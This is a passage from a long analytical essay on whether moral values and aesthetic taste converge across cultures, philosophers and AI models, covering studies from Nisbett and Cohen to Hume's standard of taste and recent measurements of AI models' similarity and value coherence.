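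This is a fair warning, but her standard is very hard to meet, because a critic can always suggest another hidden belief. The same standard would also make agreement harder to establish. If two cultures both praise courage, an outsider may have missed beliefs that make courage mean something different in each.

Doris and Plakias put more weight on a newer case, the "culture of honor" that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied in the American South. White southerners were more likely than white northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult. In one experiment, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from a fictional job applicant with a criminal record. Southern and western employers responded more warmly than northern ones if he had killed a man in a fight over his honor, but not if he had stolen a car. Nisbett and Cohen traced the difference to settlers from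 herding regions such as parts of Scotland, where a reputation for violent revenge discouraged cattle thieves.

Doris and Plakias argue that southerners and northerners can disagree about answering insults with violence without disagreeing about any relevant fact. But a southerner may believe that a man who ignores an insult will soon suffer worse. That was probably true for a herder with no police nearby, but it may be false for an office worker in Atlanta. If southerners gave up this belief and still approved of the violence, the disagreement would look much more fundamental.

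Philosophers also haven't settled which errors a fair test should remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives emotion as an example. Many philosophers treat its influence as a distortion, but others think emotions can help people notice what matters. Someone who condemns the Hopi children's game out of pity for the bird may be biased, or she may be responding to a good reason that others overlook. Until philosophers agree about cases like this, nobody can say with much confidence how much moral disagreement is fundamental.

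### Intentions and runaway cars

More recent studies have asked people in many places the same questions. For *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment*, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine. The participants heard stories in which someone took another person's property, hurt somebody, poisoned a water supply or broke a food taboo, either on purpose or by accident.

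People in every society studied took intentions or other excuses into account, but to very different degrees. People in Los Angeles judged deliberate acts much more harshly than accidents, while people on the Fijian island of Yasawa judged them only slightly more harshly. The Yasawa result is striking because many people in industrial societies think it obvious that an accident is less blameworthy than a deliberate act.

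The disagreement may still be about evidence rather than fundamental moral principles, as the usual reply to Mackie predicts. In parts of the Pacific, people think nobody can really know what is in another person's mind. A Yasawan who believes this could agree that bad intentions make an act worse and still judge by results, because results are all anyone can check.

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website chose who should die in scenarios where a self-driving car was about to crash. In most places, people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

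The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how strong these and other preferences were, and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and many Islamic countries. The preference for saving humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America. Some differences followed social conditions, roughly as Mackie would have expected. For example, people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

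The visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young, educated men, so those from different countries probably resembled one another more than the countries' populations do. They also had to pick one side in every crash, so someone who spared the child over the pensioner may have thought the choice was nearly even. Within those limits, the results resemble those of the 60-society study of cooperation, in that people mostly agreed about which considerations count but disagreed about how much weight each deserves.

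### Philosophers

Philosophers have spent years on moral arguments and know one another's objections, so their views might show what disagreement remains after careful thought. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 of them in 2020. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards antirealism. They were divided almost evenly on the main theories of right action, and some chose more than one. About 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% consequentialism.

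The philosophers agreed much more about particular questions. About 82% thought abortion in the first three months is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% thought capital punishment is impermissible. This fits Parfit's idea that rival theories can support the same verdicts. But philosophers also tend to have similar educations and politics, and many educated people who have never studied ethics hold the same views on both questions.

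The figures are hard to interpret because people choose whether to become philosophers. Suppose that half of 100 students are moral realists, and that 10 of the realists and 5 of the antirealists go on to teach philosophy. Two-thirds of the teachers will be realists, even though nobody has changed their mind. Bourget and Chalmers's earlier survey, from 2009, probably contains a real example. Only about 15% of all the philosophers were theists, compared with about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. It seems more likely that believers are drawn to the subject than that the arguments for God persuade those who study them most closely. To separate selection from learning, researchers would have to follow students for years and record who changes their mind and who leaves philosophy.

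Training may also do less to improve moral judgement than philosophers hope. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) with pairs of imaginary cases. In one case, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push somebody in front of it. People tend to judge the diversion more harshly if they have just read about the push. The order of the cases is irrelevant to whether either act is right, so it should not affect a good reasoner.

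The philosophers' judgements shifted about as much as those of other academics and of people outside universities. The order of the cases also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and think about other ways of describing the case. Neither the pause nor self-reported expertise on the issue reduced the effect.

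If an irrelevant detail can change philosophers' minds about a principle, their views are weaker evidence for both sides. Antirealists can't assume that philosophers have removed every distortion and that their remaining disagreement is fundamental, and realists can't put much trust in philosophers' agreement.

### Why liberal views spread

Mackie's argument relied on moral differences between periods as well as between societies, but moral realists can also use changes over time as evidence for their view. Michael Huemer blames most political disagreement on irrationality, but in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) he argues that over the long run societies have been converging on liberal values because those values are correct. By "liberal" he means a belief in the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and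 coercion, so most conservatives today count as liberals.

He describes large changes. Many societies once accepted slavery, which is now illegal in every country. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. In 1804 the Vice President of the United States killed a former Treasury Secretary in a duel over an insult, which would be unthinkable now. Women have gained the vote, and about half the world's countries are now democracies, while none were in 1800 by modern standards.

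Huemer thinks these moral changes happened too fast for genetic evolution to explain them, since racists did not start having fewer children in the 1960s. He accepts that people learn their values from their culture, but says this does not explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if slavery, torture, conquest and the exclusion of women had each lost support for an unrelated reason.

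Huemer's own explanation starts with a few people who see moral truths slightly better than their neighbours but cannot see far beyond their own culture. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration in the seventeenth century but would not extend it to atheists. Once a society accepts one reform, however, the next generation can see the need for another. Huemer thinks reformers usually win because they are more rational than their opponents and more likely to have influential jobs, such as writing or teaching.

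He compares this with science. Early societies had very different accounts of how the Earth formed, but astronomers in Egypt and Japan now agree. On this view, early moral disagreement is no more surprising than early disagreement about astronomy.

One weakness is that influential and reflective people have often supported the other side. Huemer himself quotes the celebrated writers Friedrich Nietzsche, Henry Adams and Émile Zola in praise of war. He needs to show only that such people tend to be right more often than others, but he has to do so without relying on the liberal values he is trying to defend. Otherwise, as Forethought points out, it is trivial that history has moved towards modern values, and unsurprising that people with modern values approve.

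Michael Smith also treated past moral agreement as a sign that people can discover moral facts. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies that people can come to agree through causes unrelated to reasons, so a moral realist needs separate evidence that they agreed for the right reasons.

### Explanations without moral truth

In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) offers two causes that could push many societies in a liberal direction whether or not liberalism is true. The first is self-interest. Most people don't want a ruler to abuse them or a neighbour to kill them, so they demand better treatment when they have enough power to get it. The second is empathy, which has more effect once people feel safe. Cofnas thinks natural selection explains empathy without reference to moral truth, much as Street argued about values in general.

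Cofnas uses the French Revolution as an example. The revolutionaries demanded equality for themselves in 1789 but did not give it to women, and Olympe de Gouges answered with a declaration of women's rights in 1791. He asks why men who had discovered a truth about equality would apply it only to men. Huemer could reply that, like Locke, they saw only part of the truth. The episode fits both accounts, so it doesn't help much in deciding between them.

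The fall in violence is better evidence for Cofnas. The American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, but Americans already disapproved of murder then. Better policing can reduce killing without any change in values. Cofnas also quotes a warrior from the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people known for frequent wars, who said that his people were tired of fighting but could not trust their enemies to stop. He seems to have wanted peace as much as any modern liberal, but to have lacked a government that could enforce it.

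In *Convergence and Compromise*, the Forethought essay, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give three more explanations:

- Liberal values may have spread in one big wave that could easily have been a different wave. If China had industrialised first, or if Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be less individualistic or more authoritarian.
- Liberal values may suit industrial and post-industrial economies, perhaps because societies that hold them become richer.
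- Globalisation may have put pressure on countries to conform, because shared values make trade easier and war less likely.

Power and economic interest can work together. Britain used its power to make other countries end the slave trade, but it might not have done so if its own economy had still depended on slaves. Nigel Pleasants argues that people had long known the moral objections to slavery, and that abolitionists succeeded only when wage labour offered a practical alternative. Huemer could reply that self-interest had stopped people from accepting those objections. But then economic change would explain when abolition happened, and moral insight would explain at most why opinion turned against slavery.

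### Have values been converging?

All these explanations depend on moral views having converged. The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, gives reason to doubt that they did so in recent decades. Researchers compared national answers to 40 of its questions, using responses from 406,185 people in 76 countries. By 2022, countries had moved further apart on 27 of the 40. The gaps grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience, mainly because rich Western countries changed faster than the rest. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the spread between countries more than doubled.

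| Question | Country | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is obedience an important quality in a child? (share saying yes) | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (0 = never, 1 = always) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Australia and Pakistan began close together and moved in opposite directions. Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30 because Canada changed more. A realist can explain the growing gap between Canada and Hong Kong by saying that some societies learn faster than others. Australia and Pakistan are harder for her to explain, unless she can point to something that distorted people's judgement in one of those countries.

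Forty years is short compared with the centuries Huemer discusses, and the divergence slowed in the later surveys. The divergence also doesn't undo the worldwide abolition of slavery. But *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, doubts the longer trend too. It argues that moral views have changed but not converged, since opinions may vary as much now as they did thousands of years ago. It also argues that growing wealth explains differences in values much better than the gradual discovery of moral truth does.

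The survey only partly supports that explanation. Countries with similar incomes tend to have similar values. But while income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020, their views on homosexuality moved apart. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries' values have become more alike, perhaps because the countries influence one another or because their economies and institutions have become more similar.

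### How to tell the explanations apart

Huemer and Cofnas both expect liberal values to spread, so finding that they have spread cannot show which of them is right. Better evidence would come from situations in which the causes they propose would lead to different values.

If liberal values depend on the economy, they should weaken when the economy stops rewarding them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI might cause this by removing the economic value of human labour. If people still supported equal rights several generations later, the economic explanation would look weak. If people support equal rights only because other countries expect it, they should say different things in private and in public, and their support should fall when the pressure ends. But Germany and Japan kept their democratic values long after the Allied occupations, so this test can miss views that began under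 pressure and later became sincere.

The idea of one contingent wave is the hardest to test, because nobody can rerun history with a different winner. The best substitute would be a group of societies that adopted the same reforms despite having little contact with one another. The abolition of slavery isn't a clear example, because Britain helped spread it, and few societies are now isolated enough to provide another.

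Self-interest and empathy should mostly help those who can demand better treatment or arouse sympathy, while moral insight should sometimes help others too. Animals are a poor test of this difference. They can't organise a protest, but they do arouse sympathy, so Cofnas can explain why many people have become more concerned about them. Practice has also moved against that concern, since factory farms did not exist in 1900 and people now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in them.

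The strongest evidence that reasoning can bring people to shared values would be several societies, with different economies and little contact, each coming to accept the same demanding duty towards beings that could neither bargain nor arouse pity. None of the reforms on Huemer's list is like this. Even such a case would not prove moral realism, because people who already cared about their neighbours might extend that concern to anyone they could not consistently exclude. A mind that started without any such concern could not reach the duty in this way.

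## Whether taste in art converges

A mind without human concern for others might never share human morality, and a mind without human feelings might be even less likely to share human taste. David Hume thought that beauty is a feeling in the person contemplating an object, not a quality of the object. But he pointed out in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that hardly anyone believes in practice that all tastes are equally good, though some people infer this because a feeling of pleasure can't be false. A reader who thought the minor poet John Ogilby was as good as John Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as a mountain.

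### Hume's true judges

Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one taste can be better than another. Two men taste wine from a large barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

Hume thought that works of art also have qualities that naturally please or displease human beings, and that most people miss many of them. A true judge needs five things to notice them and respond properly:

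- good sense, to see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose
- delicacy, to pick out small details
- practice with that kind of art
- comparison with other works, since someone who has seen only crude paintings may admire a bad one
- freedom from prejudice, including friendship with the artist and the assumptions of her own time and place

For Hume, the joint verdict of people with all five is the standard of taste.

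Some critics think this is circular, because it defines the best art as what true judges like and may have to identify true judges by whether they like the best art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that the five marks avoid the circle but raise another problem, because someone must decide whether a critic has made the right comparisons or has delicate enough taste. Hume held that these are questions of fact, which people can argue about like any others.

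Hume seems right about delicacy, which a blind tasting could test. But the key proved only that the two men had tasted something real. If a third man had tasted the iron and liked it, finding the key would not have shown that he was wrong to like it. In the same way, agreeing on the number of lost jobs did not settle how much weight adviser C should give them. Hume also needed to claim that healthy human minds take pleasure in much the same things. His evidence was that Homer had pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later.

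Even so, Hume accepted two blameless sources of disagreement. One is temperament, which might lead a reader to prefer the love poet Ovid at 20, the more reflective Horace at 40 and the historian Tacitus at 50. The other is the customs of a reader's age and country, which make it easier to enjoy stories about familiar ways of life. Hume still thought it a mistake for a critic to approve of only one kind of writing. So two of his judges could have different favourites but agree that Ovid and Tacitus are both great, and the same might be true of Olivia and Felicity with Matisse and Picasso.

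Hume was less tolerant of differences in morals than of differences in customs. He could excuse an ancient poet for making princesses fetch water, but he thought a poem was worse if it presented cruelty without disapproval. If he was right, critics who disagree about ethics will also disagree about some works of art.

Philosophers dispute how far Hume's true judges would agree. The blog post *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2016) quotes Malcolm Budd, who saw no reason why people with the five qualities Hume required of a true judge should feel the same about a work, and James Shelley, who replied that true judges never disagree. Part of the dispute is whether Hume meant real critics, in which case their agreement is a prediction that could turn out false, or perfect ones, whose agreement is much harder to test.

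### Kant's demand for agreement

Immanuel Kant agreed with Hume that judgements of beauty rest on pleasure. But he thought that this pleasure, unlike that of a good meal, does not involve desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* explains. Kant argued in his *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that someone who enjoys a sweet wine can accept that it is pleasant only to her, but if she calls a building beautiful, she demands that everyone else agree.

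Someone who finds a building beautiful can't prove that others should agree. No rule determines which buildings are beautiful, and majority opinion doesn't settle it either. In Kant's example, a young poet is convinced that his poem is beautiful, though his friends and the public dislike it. Kant thought the poet should not give up his judgement merely because they disagree, but may change his mind later, when practice has made him a better judge.

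Kant based the demand on mental powers that all people share. He thought a beautiful object sets imagination and understanding working in harmony, which people feel as pleasure. But different objects could have this effect on different people, even if they all have these powers. Kant's argument is therefore better at explaining why people expect agreement about beauty than at showing that they will reach it. He also thought that beauty exists only for beings who are both rational and animal, whereas moral goodness holds for every rational being. On his view, an AI without a body might be bound by the same moral law as humans but have no sense of beauty.

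### Why care what ideal critics enjoy?

In a 2002 paper on Hume, the American philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why someone who is not an ideal critic should care what ideal critics enjoy. A person who loves sentimental ballads gets real pleasure from them and is not obviously missing anything.

Levinson's answer begins with masterpieces, the works that people in many times and places have continued to value. An ideal critic can appreciate these works fully and is therefore a good guide to which other works can provide the most rewarding experiences. The lover of ballads would like such experiences too, so she has a reason to follow the critic's advice. This is a reasonable argument for trying a string quartet but a weaker one for years of training, since she already enjoys ballads and may never learn to enjoy the quartet as the critic does.

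Levinson later worried that if everybody took the advice and ideal critics all preferred the same works, people would become more alike as they approached the ideal. A person's preferences in art are part of who she is, and he called the whole set of them her aesthetic personality. He suggested three ways people could still differ: they would have reached the same taste by different routes, they could have different favourites among equally good works, and they could experience the same works differently.

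Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, finds these replies unconvincing. A person's history may explain her preferences, but it isn't itself a preference. If one critic wants to look at a Warhol today and another wants a Motherwell, the difference may be only a passing mood. If two critics like all the same paintings, plays and songs, they probably have similar experiences of them, since those experiences are their reasons for liking them. Riggle also doubts that the loss of individuality counts against the ideal, because something can be an ideal even when there are good practical reasons not to pursue it.

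The reply about equally good works seems stronger than he allows. A preference for Tacitus over Ovid that has lasted thirty years is not a passing mood. If ideal critics can have lasting favourites, they could agree completely about the merit of books and still choose to read different ones.

### How much taste people share

Psychologists can measure how much ordinary people agree in their tastes. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* distinguishes shared taste, which makes people like the same things, from private taste, which is particular to each person. It builds on a method that the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used to estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from each.

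Suppose Olivia and Felicity rate four photographs out of 10.

| Photograph | Olivia | Felicity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Forest | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Car park | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Rubbish heap | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

Felicity's ratings are 1 point higher on average, which shows only that she is more generous. The photographs' averages are each 2 points from the overall average of 5.5, so the shared part of the variation is 2², or 4. After adjusting for generosity and each photograph's average, every rating still differs by 1 point from what would be expected. For example, Olivia likes the lake 1 point more than expected and the forest 1 point less. The private part is therefore 1², or 1, so 80% of the variation in taste is shared and 20% is private. Real studies also ask people to rate the pictures again, because a difference that disappears the next day reflects a passing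 mood rather than taste.

The result depends heavily on the choice of pictures. If the two women had rated only the lake and the forest, the two pictures would have had equal average ratings, and none of the variation would have been shared. Hume similarly thought that people treat all tastes as equal only when the works they compare are close in merit. A study that includes pictures of rubbish heaps will therefore find more agreement than one that includes only lakes, even with the same participants.

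Hönekopp found that private and shared taste had roughly equal influence on judgements of faces. Edward Vessel and colleagues (2018) found that people agreed more about images of faces and natural landscapes than about images of buildings and works of art. *Experiencing beauty in everyday life* mentions a possible evolutionary explanation for taste in faces. Symmetry may be a sign of good genes, so people who found symmetrical faces beautiful may have chosen healthier partners. If so, a mind that did not evolve by choosing partners would have no particular reason to share the preference.

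Art may divide people because it can please them in many ways. According to *Aesthetic experience models human learning*, one listener may enjoy the tempo of a piece, another its harmony, and another the skill of the player. Some people respond most strongly to paintings that inspire awe, and others to those that inspire fear. Two critics could notice everything in a work and still weigh its qualities differently, as value pluralists would expect.

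If genes shape private taste, identical twins should agree more than fraternal twins do. Laura Germine and colleagues (2015) tested this by asking 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex fraternal twins to rate faces. Genes explained only about a fifth of the variation in private taste. Most of the rest came from experiences that twins brought up together do not share, such as the particular people each had met.

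A later twin study, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared across visual domains*, measured how typical each person's taste was. For abstract images, the researchers found that growing up in the same family affected this, but found no sign that genes did. This is unusual, because family upbringing generally explains less of the difference between adults than genes do. It suggests that people can learn a conventional taste in abstract images at home, and that some agreement about art would then have a common cause.

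### Chords and lullabies

Most people who take part in such studies have grown up with the same films, advertisements and music, so their agreement may not extend to other cultures. Josh McDermott and colleagues (2016) tested this with the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon and traditionally do not sing or play in harmony. Western listeners tend to prefer consonant chords, which they hear as smooth and stable, over dissonant ones, which they hear as tense. The Tsimane rated both equally pleasant. People in a Bolivian town and city preferred the consonant chords, and Americans did so more strongly.

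The Tsimane rated laughter as more pleasant than gasps, so they understood the task. They also disliked roughness, the harsh beating sound that some pairs of close notes produce. A dislike of roughness may therefore be common to all humans, but a preference for consonance, which many musicians had thought natural, apparently is not.

Samuel Mehr and colleagues (2019) found more agreement when they studied how people use and recognize songs. They drew on anthropologists' descriptions of singing in 60 societies and on recordings of lullabies, dance songs, love songs and healing songs from many parts of the world. Every society they studied had music, and people used it in similar situations. Listeners who heard a song from an unfamiliar culture guessed its type correctly more often than they would have by chance.

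These findings are compatible because McDermott tested what people like and Mehr tested what people do with songs. Someone can recognise a lullaby as soothing without wanting to hear it again, and an AI could likewise learn to recognise lullabies without finding any of them beautiful. Slow, quiet songs probably calm babies everywhere, so lullabies are a good example of shared circumstances leading to similar solutions.

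In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, 22 classically trained women sang melodies as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias, and listeners differed greatly in which voices they liked. All the singers were trained, so listeners may have disagreed because the performances were similar in quality.

### Hits that listeners made by imitation

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment, known as the Music Lab, that showed how imitation can produce agreement about music. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others into eight groups and also showed them how often people in their own group had downloaded each song.

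Seeing the download counts made the popular songs more popular, and different songs became hits in different groups. The song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th among visitors who chose independently, but first in one group that saw the counts and 40th in another. Much of the agreement in the group where it came first was due to a few early downloads, though anyone who saw only that group might have thought its members had a strong shared taste for the song. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

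Salganik and Watts then ran a 2008 study in which they showed people reversed rankings, so that the least popular songs seemed to be the most popular. Many of these songs did become popular, but the very best songs gradually regained their popularity.

That recovery is some support for Hume's test of time. However, the test assumes that later readers judge Homer for themselves, and most have heard from teachers that he is great. Hume himself wrote that many people enjoy a fine passage only once someone has pointed it out, and that each new admirer converts others. A teacher may help readers notice something they had missed, or may just make them feel they ought to like the passage. Better evidence would come from readers who admired Homer without knowing his reputation.

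### Rivers of time

AI models seem to have similar writing habits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They used a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score about 0.1.

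The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of the sets of 50 answers from a single model. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese developer Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their answers seemed to form two groups on a plot, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

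In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reanalysed these results and collected new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They confirmed that one metaphor for time dominated. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 new answers and in 90.2% of 2,150 of the original ones. A weaver appeared in only 13.6% of the new answers, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. Some answers offered several metaphors. But time produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, so it exaggerates how similar the models' writing usually is.

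Their main objection is that two answers to the same request will score as more similar than two answers to unrelated requests, even if the ideas are quite different, because the answers share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, compared with 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request in one of Jiang's tests. Answering the same request therefore explains much of the similarity but not all of it, since Jiang's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

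Neither team measured how similar human answers would be. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so a model that does so may be repeating a common human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

The models also used their favourite ideas less often when the researchers told them to write as a poet known for startling images, or to guess what most models would say and do something else. Among answers with one identifiable idea, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas didn't clearly rise, and more answers became hard to classify. Still, if a model readily drops the river when asked for originality, its usual choice of the river doesn't show that it thinks the river is the best metaphor for time.

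### AI models as critics

Agreement about which works are best is better evidence of convergence in taste than similarity between the works people produce. Twenty poets might all write about rivers and disagree about whose poem is best, while others might write about different subjects and all choose the same poem. The most useful experiments therefore ask AI models to judge work as well as produce it.

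Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from language models and from reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. The scores matched the human averages less well when people rated the answers as similar in quality or when they disagreed with one another.

Some of that drop would happen with any critic. Ranking a lake above a rubbish heap is easier than choosing between two lakes, so the match should weaken when all the answers are about equally good. Also, when people disagree strongly, their average may not be anyone's view. If half of them give a poem 5 and half give it 1, a model that gives it 3 matches the average exactly but doesn't agree with any of them.

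The experiment also compared the models with people, not with one another. Suppose two AI critics each have a correlation of 0.5 with the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Human opinion then accounts for a quarter of the variation in each critic's scores. The correlation between the two critics could be anywhere from 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, if the other three-quarters are exact opposites, to 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, if they are identical. Comparing each critic with people would not show whether the two tend to agree or disagree with each other.

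Similar writing habits could also affect the models' judgements. Schaeffer and colleagues cite evidence that language models prefer text that resembles their own, and that their ratings change with the wording of the instructions. Two models trained on much the same text might therefore rate each other's poems highly because the style is familiar. A fairer test would have several models rank human poems of similar quality in unfamiliar styles, then repeat the ranking with differently worded instructions. If the models still agreed, that would rule out a preference for their own style, but they could all have learned the same preference from the same critics.

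## Whether today's AI models agree, and why

AI advisers might also agree about ethics or politics because they learned from the same sources. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions at little cost, so they have plenty of evidence about how far models agree. But the evidence is hard to interpret, because models agree almost perfectly when asked in some ways and disagree constantly when asked in others.

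### Parrots, earthquakes and taxes

The best-known evidence for agreement comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers described 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. This was a forced choice, so the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

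They then looked for scores, or utilities, that would account for the choices. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies a little each time the model considers it, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a parrot has a mean utility of 1 and an umbrella has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts all the scores until such predictions fit the real choices as closely as possible. No scores will fit well if a model often prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle like this.

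Each model now has a list of utilities, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. It is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. Mazeika and colleagues found that cosine similarity was higher between models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

A high similarity can still hide disagreement about the questions people argue over. In this invented example, two advisers disagree about tax.

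| Outcome | Adviser D | Adviser E |
|---|---|---|
| A famine ends | 3 | 3 |
| An earthquake destroys a city | −3 | −3 |
| Taxes rise | 1 | −1 |
| Taxes fall | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying the two columns row by row and adding the results gives 16. Dividing that by the product of the columns' vector lengths, which are both √20, gives a similarity of 0.8. Some of the convergence might therefore arise only because more capable models all know that earthquakes are worse than parrots.

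Mazeika and colleagues also tested politics separately, with 150 proposals for American policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. For comparison, they had a language model simulate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and party averages. On a plot of the results, left and right separated clearly, and most of the AI models sat close together on the left, which fits earlier reports of their political leaning. The simulated politicians may be caricatures, but that casts more doubt on where the AI models sit politically than on whether most of them have similar views.

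The researchers hypothesize that the models agree because they learned from overlapping text. If so, the agreement has a common cause. This hypothesis is consistent with more capable models agreeing more. Larger models usually learn from more text and so probably share more of it, which means overlap would rise with ability.

### Happiness and the alligator

Two models can share values only if each has fairly stable values. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that models do. They reason that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, they took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. One set ran from ten minutes of faint contentment to ten minutes of the most intense happiness a person had ever felt. They had models choose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20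 times each. A coherent model should never choose an outcome less often as it gets better.

The models picked the better of two versions 97.3% of the time, according to MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, an online summary of the study. But when they compared each version on a ladder with a fixed alternative, only 59.5% of the ladders produced no reversals. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for example, had to choose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator from death. At two steps up the ladder, it became less likely to choose the happiness.

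The test is strict in that a single small dip makes a series of seven fail, but lenient in that a model that always saves the alligator passes. The overall percentage is therefore a poor measure of how confused the models are, and comparisons between models are more informative. Letting the smallest version of GPT-5.4 reason before it answered raised its score from 25.3% to 58.2%, about the same as the full-sized version scored with reasoning. A medium-sized version scored higher than both, at 74.3%, which fits poorly with Mazeika's claim that coherence grows with scale.

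GLM-4.5 scored 10.1% in its base form and over 70% after the later training in which developers shape how a model behaves. If consistent values appear mainly during that later training, developers probably have a large influence on what those values are.

The values a model expresses can also depend on the format of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, asked models to settle everyday dilemmas in a few words, and separately to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments with the most important first. The values behind a model's short answers were only weakly related to the values it put first in its lists, and lists of different lengths didn't match well either. These were small models from 2024, and larger ones may be more consistent.

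The gap hasn't disappeared in larger models. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models 3,000 practical dilemmas and a standard questionnaire about ten basic values. The correlation between the values a model endorsed and those it acted on averaged 0.32. People were not much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.41 among 47 participants.

The same study reports the strongest agreement in this literature, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between every pair of models in the dilemmas. However, the models' average also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average of the 47 people, who almost certainly did not agree about every dilemma. The measure seems to compare how often each value wins overall. Two advisers who each put honesty before loyalty half the time would look identical, even if they never did so in the same dilemma.

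### Scenarios built to be hard

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for disagreement instead in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (2025). They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. They also had the models write versions in which the user strongly favoured one of the values. In one scenario, a user wants to promise a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. In another, a user wants an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral lesson.

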